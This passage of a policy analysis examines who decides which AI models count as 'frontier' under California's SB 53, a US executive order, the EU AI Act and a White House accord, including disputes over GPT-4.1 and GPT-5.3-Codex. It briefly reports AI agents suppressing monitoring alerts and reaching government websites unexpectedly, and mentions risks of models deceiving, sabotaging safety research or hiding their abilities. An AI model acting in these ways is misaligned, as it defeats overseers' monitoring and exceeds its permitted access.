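Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on the developer. They point out that a small organisation can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek did, while a threshold based on overall size could cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI research is a better measure than the number of employees and largely avoids covering such companies, but it can still miss small developers of risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how the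 law should deal with them. GLM-5.2 shows that such models are already a concern, at least in hacking.

Company-level regulation also does not determine what the public learns about an individual release. OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company in April 2025, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal doesn't specify whether GPT-4.1 would have needed a disclosure at launch. OpenAI could have said that a model weaker than o3 brought no substantial gain in capability. The model might then have appeared in the next regular report, perhaps months after customers had switched to it, and that report might have gone only to the government. Someone would still have to choose a baseline and a test to decide what counts as a substantial gain.

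Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach to model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave, suggests a way to fill this gap. They would let a company divide its products into models however it likes, as long as an up-to-date spec covers everything it offers to the public. A law could apply the same rule to safety reports. OpenAI could then have covered GPT-4.1 with another model's report only if that report's findings were also true of GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1's jailbreak scores suggest that they were not.

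ARI's blueprint combines the two approaches. Compute and spending determine which companies the law covers, and a covered company must publish its evaluation results with every model it releases to the public. The company therefore can't avoid a report by deciding that a model isn't frontier. The blueprint doesn't specify how thorough the evaluation of a minor release must be, and a capability screen could settle that. But the law still wouldn't cover a developer below either the compute or the spending threshold, however capable its models are.

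## Who makes the designation and who checks it

Whether a rule is based on compute, capability or spending, someone has to apply it to each model. The developer can decide, a government agency can decide, or an outside auditor can check the developer's decision. All three arrangements existed in some form by late 2026, but developers still make the decision for most releases.

### When the developer decides

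Before release, a developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It has the training records, the unfinished versions, the results of internal tests and the impressions of staff who have used the model for weeks. It can also make the designation early and with almost no extra work.

The developer has a stake in which models count as frontier. If it applies the label to fewer models, it may be able to release sooner, and critics have less to quote. But a broader label helps sales and lets the company show, after an accident, that it had taken precautions. Developers are probably most tempted to leave a model out when the label brings heavy obligations.

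Outsiders can discover a mistake if they can compare what the company did with what it promised. Otherwise they depend on an incident or an employee who speaks up. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 with a full system card, but the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that the release lacked safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so failing to follow one can now be a breach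 of the law.

The accusation ran as follows:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
2. For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.
4. OpenAI therefore broke its framework, and with it the law.

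OpenAI rejected the second step. It said the safeguards are necessary only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

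Before OpenAI gave this reading of the rule, a critic of the April 2025 framework had suggested that long-range autonomy might determine when these safeguards apply. This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the condition to release this model, but it also means the company had about ten months to fix the wording.

The finding on autonomy is harder to defend, because OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model fell short on long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that definitively either. The proxy tests gave some support for the second assumption, which may have been correct. But OpenAI had written the rule, and it also interpreted the rule, chose the tests and judged the results while a finished model was waiting for release.

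OpenAI also interpreted its own terms, "frontier model" and "plausible chance", in the case of GPT-4.1. In February, outsiders had more information to check, because the system card included the High rating, the claim about autonomy and OpenAI's interpretation of the rule. The Midas Project made its accusation within days.

### Penalties and enforcement in California

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance also count, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse OpenAI if a court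 found that the company had failed to follow its framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so Fortune's estimate of "millions of dollars" for OpenAI assumes several violations. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, a single maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may be deterred more by damage to their reputation and the prospect of having to defend their reasoning in court.

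The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't seem to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

The California attorney general's office's known actions against OpenAI concern the breach of Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena that followed as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities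 and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

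Neither news report mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. If the complaint relies on older, general laws, that would be consistent with the gaps in SB 53, which required no transparency report for the unreleased model and probably no incident report. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so a company can't avoid such a claim by deciding that a model isn't frontier or hasn't been deployed.

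The suit may also affect what companies publish. Bonta complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", but he also cites the company's own reports, including its disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that voluntary disclosure is risky, which strengthens the case for requiring it of every developer.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

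The federal government makes its own designation, for one kind of danger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The procedure has five steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
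2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
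5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, and the public may wait longer. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government's access could begin on 30 January, and general release might follow weeks after 1 March. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

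The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It doesn't require anyone to publish a safety report, the threshold, or the names of the covered models. The designation concerns only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

Participation in the programme is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers "can't decline the label". The text supports him, because the NSA Director's power to designate models is separate from the voluntary framework. But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so unwanted designations would mostly come after release.

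### What is known about the framework since August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, and that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

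Public information about the framework's scope comes mainly from anonymous sources. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), cites people who said the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking". They thought it was likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything. They also warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

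If this account is accurate, the government judges models against the best ones available, so a model with last year's hacking ability would no longer qualify once better models exist. Semafor reports that Politico's sources expected the vetting to cover only top-tier products and exempt lower-cost software, so a release like GPT-4.1 would not be covered.

Models with open weights are exempt, including those from China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since developers can't recall open weights, but it has practical reasons. A voluntary American programme has little influence over Chinese developers, and the NSA can test an open model without permission, though only after the model is available to everyone.

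It isn't clear how far the programme is operating. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but did not say whether any of them had supplied an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covers. It doesn't seem to have been published since.

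The government may also have reduced what it publishes about its other tests. In a June letter, Senator Budd asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had received orders to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If officials gave that order, they did not apply it completely, because results from the centre's joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI later became public.

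### What the NSA knows and what it wants

The NSA can run the same test on unreleased models from competing companies, which no developer can do. It also knows about secret software flaws and foreign hacking operations, so it can judge better than a developer how a test score relates to a real attack. But it sees an unreleased model only if the company provides it, and for 30 days at most. The developer has had the model for months and knows how to get the best performance out of it.

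The government's interests are also mixed. The order's stated policy is to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", which favours a high threshold that covers few models. The NSA, which measures how dangerous a model is, could gain from a low threshold, because every designation is an opportunity to obtain a powerful hacking tool early. Kosiba said that the agency wants access to "all the models". According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it already uses Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

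An agency in that position might prefer that the public not know about a dangerous model. There is no evidence that the NSA has made a designation for this reason, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the threshold is classified and the decisions are unpublished.

### Secrecy and the case for a public threshold

The best reason for secrecy is to protect the test questions. Hickok (2026), who criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that if the government published the questions, adversaries could work out which attacks it can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little.

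A Semafor columnist offers a different defence. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that officials have much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is immature, and compares the situation with the early decades of aviation. Immature methods are a reason to be patient with the government, but a poor argument for classification, because outside researchers could help improve them.

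Neither argument requires a secret threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant De Mooy makes the comparison with export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which encryption software or computer hardware needs review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tests products.

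The government could make a similar division for AI. It could announce that the designation covers any model that can complete a 30-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, and keep the network's design secret. An adversary would learn little from the announcement, since AISI already publishes results from a similar test. A developer could build its own simulation and predict, at least roughly, whether the government would designate its model.

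Publishing a threshold would let other researchers test a released model against it and question the company's choice. Some uncertainty would remain, because a developer's simulation might be easier or harder than the government's. A company could also aim to finish just below the published level, but developers can already run weak tests and never ask the NSA for a decision.

Correcting errors is a separate problem. A developer may not receive the assessment at all, and the order provides no appeal. Hickok notes that it also has no requirement for an unclassified summary to Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. De Mooy proposes several remedies:

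- a written explanation of each decision, with only narrow redactions for national security;
- an appeal to a different government authority;
- a maximum period for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
- annual unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

These would help a developer that objected to a designation. They would help less if the NSA wrongly left a model out, because its developer would have no reason to complain. The annual figures wouldn't reveal the mistake either unless they included the models' names.

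*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, goes further than De Mooy. It would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require particular safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them. Setting the levels in six months would be difficult because testers still disagree about how to measure the dangers.

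### Pressure behind a voluntary programme

Some critics believe that the programme is voluntary only in name. Conner argued this earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He cites three events from the summer of 2026. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

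The action against Anthropic was not based on a threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary because it followed an apparent report of a jailbreak rather than a formal test. The models were unavailable for 19 days, according to De Mooy, and customers had no warning.

These events show that the government can stop or delay a release despite the disclaimers in the executive order. They are weaker evidence about the framework itself, which officials did not finish until August. Conner, whose organisation regularly criticises the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, what happened in June gives companies good reason to cooperate. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged afterwards.

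Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process. In that process, an agency usually publishes a proposed threshold, takes comments and defends its choice in court if someone sues. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about the benchmark and considers a government test of dangerous ability a better basis for oversight than the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The two views are compatible, because Congress could adopt the test and add a public threshold, deadlines and a way to appeal.

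The administration may still change the arrangement. On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is due around the start of February 2027.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

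An outside check can apply to the rule itself or to a company's decision about one model. California has a check on the rule. Each year, its Department of Technology must assess whether SB 53's definitions still fit the technology and send recommendations to the Legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments until 1 June 2026.

The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that have "external verifiability", meaning that people other than the developer can check them. The current definition of a frontier model is hard for outsiders to check because training compute is usually secret. The revenue test for a large developer is also hard to check if the company is private and doesn't publish its accounts. The Legislature could largely solve the compute problem by adding a line for the compute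 figure to the transparency report and requiring developers just below the threshold to file the figure too.

The department must also align the definitions with any adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It could hardly adopt the NSA's threshold, because that number is classified and outsiders could not verify it.

In this review, the department has to assess the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is not required to assess "substantially modified version", the phrase that determines whether most updates need a new report. The department also does not review individual releases, so it would not have ruled on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

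### The European AI Office

In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, including the training compute. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

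Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information, so a false compute figure could lead to a fine even if nobody outside the Commission sees it.

The European system is the strongest check on a developer that leaves a model out, because these powers let the Commission demand evidence before it decides whether to designate the model. The provider can challenge the decision in court. But the AI Office has to know which models to ask about, and it has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. The powers are also too new to have much of a record.

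The Commission has its own interest in how many models it designates. Designating more gives it more influence over the industry, but also more reports to read and more disputes with American companies and the US government. It publishes a list of designated models, so critics can at least question an omission.

### Auditors that companies hire

Unlike California, Illinois requires audits, under SB 315. The federal government recommends outside auditors but does not require them. NIST, the NSA and CISA included them in the voluntary practices for handling AI incidents published on 16 October, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

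An auditor can see confidential material and is less involved in the release than the company's own staff. But it sees only what its contract allows. An auditor that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to accept a label that covers few models, though a broader one would mean more models to audit and higher fees.

The largest planned use of hired auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called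 it morally binding.

On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

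Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. One company's auditor might examine the raw results of every dangerous-capability test while another's only confirms that the company has a procedure, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed an outside audit.

The outside checks differ in whether they can correct a decision about one model:

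| Check | What it examines | Power over one designation | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology | Three definitions in SB 53, every year | None; recommends changes to the law | Legislature |
| European AI Office | Individual models and their providers | The Commission can designate the model | Commission and provider; list of designated models is public |
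| Auditor under the White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | None; reports to the company | Committee of the company's board |

The accord's auditors could still help with designation if companies let them look beyond the models already labelled frontier. Financial auditors similarly search for debts missing from a company's accounts, for instance by examining payments made after year-end. An AI auditor could start from a list of everything the company has released, including previews and updates. The auditor would pick some models that had no safety report, recalculate their training compute from the company's records and repeat a few of the dangerous-capability tests. For GPT-4.1, that would have meant obtaining the unpublished compute figure and the biology and hacking scores.
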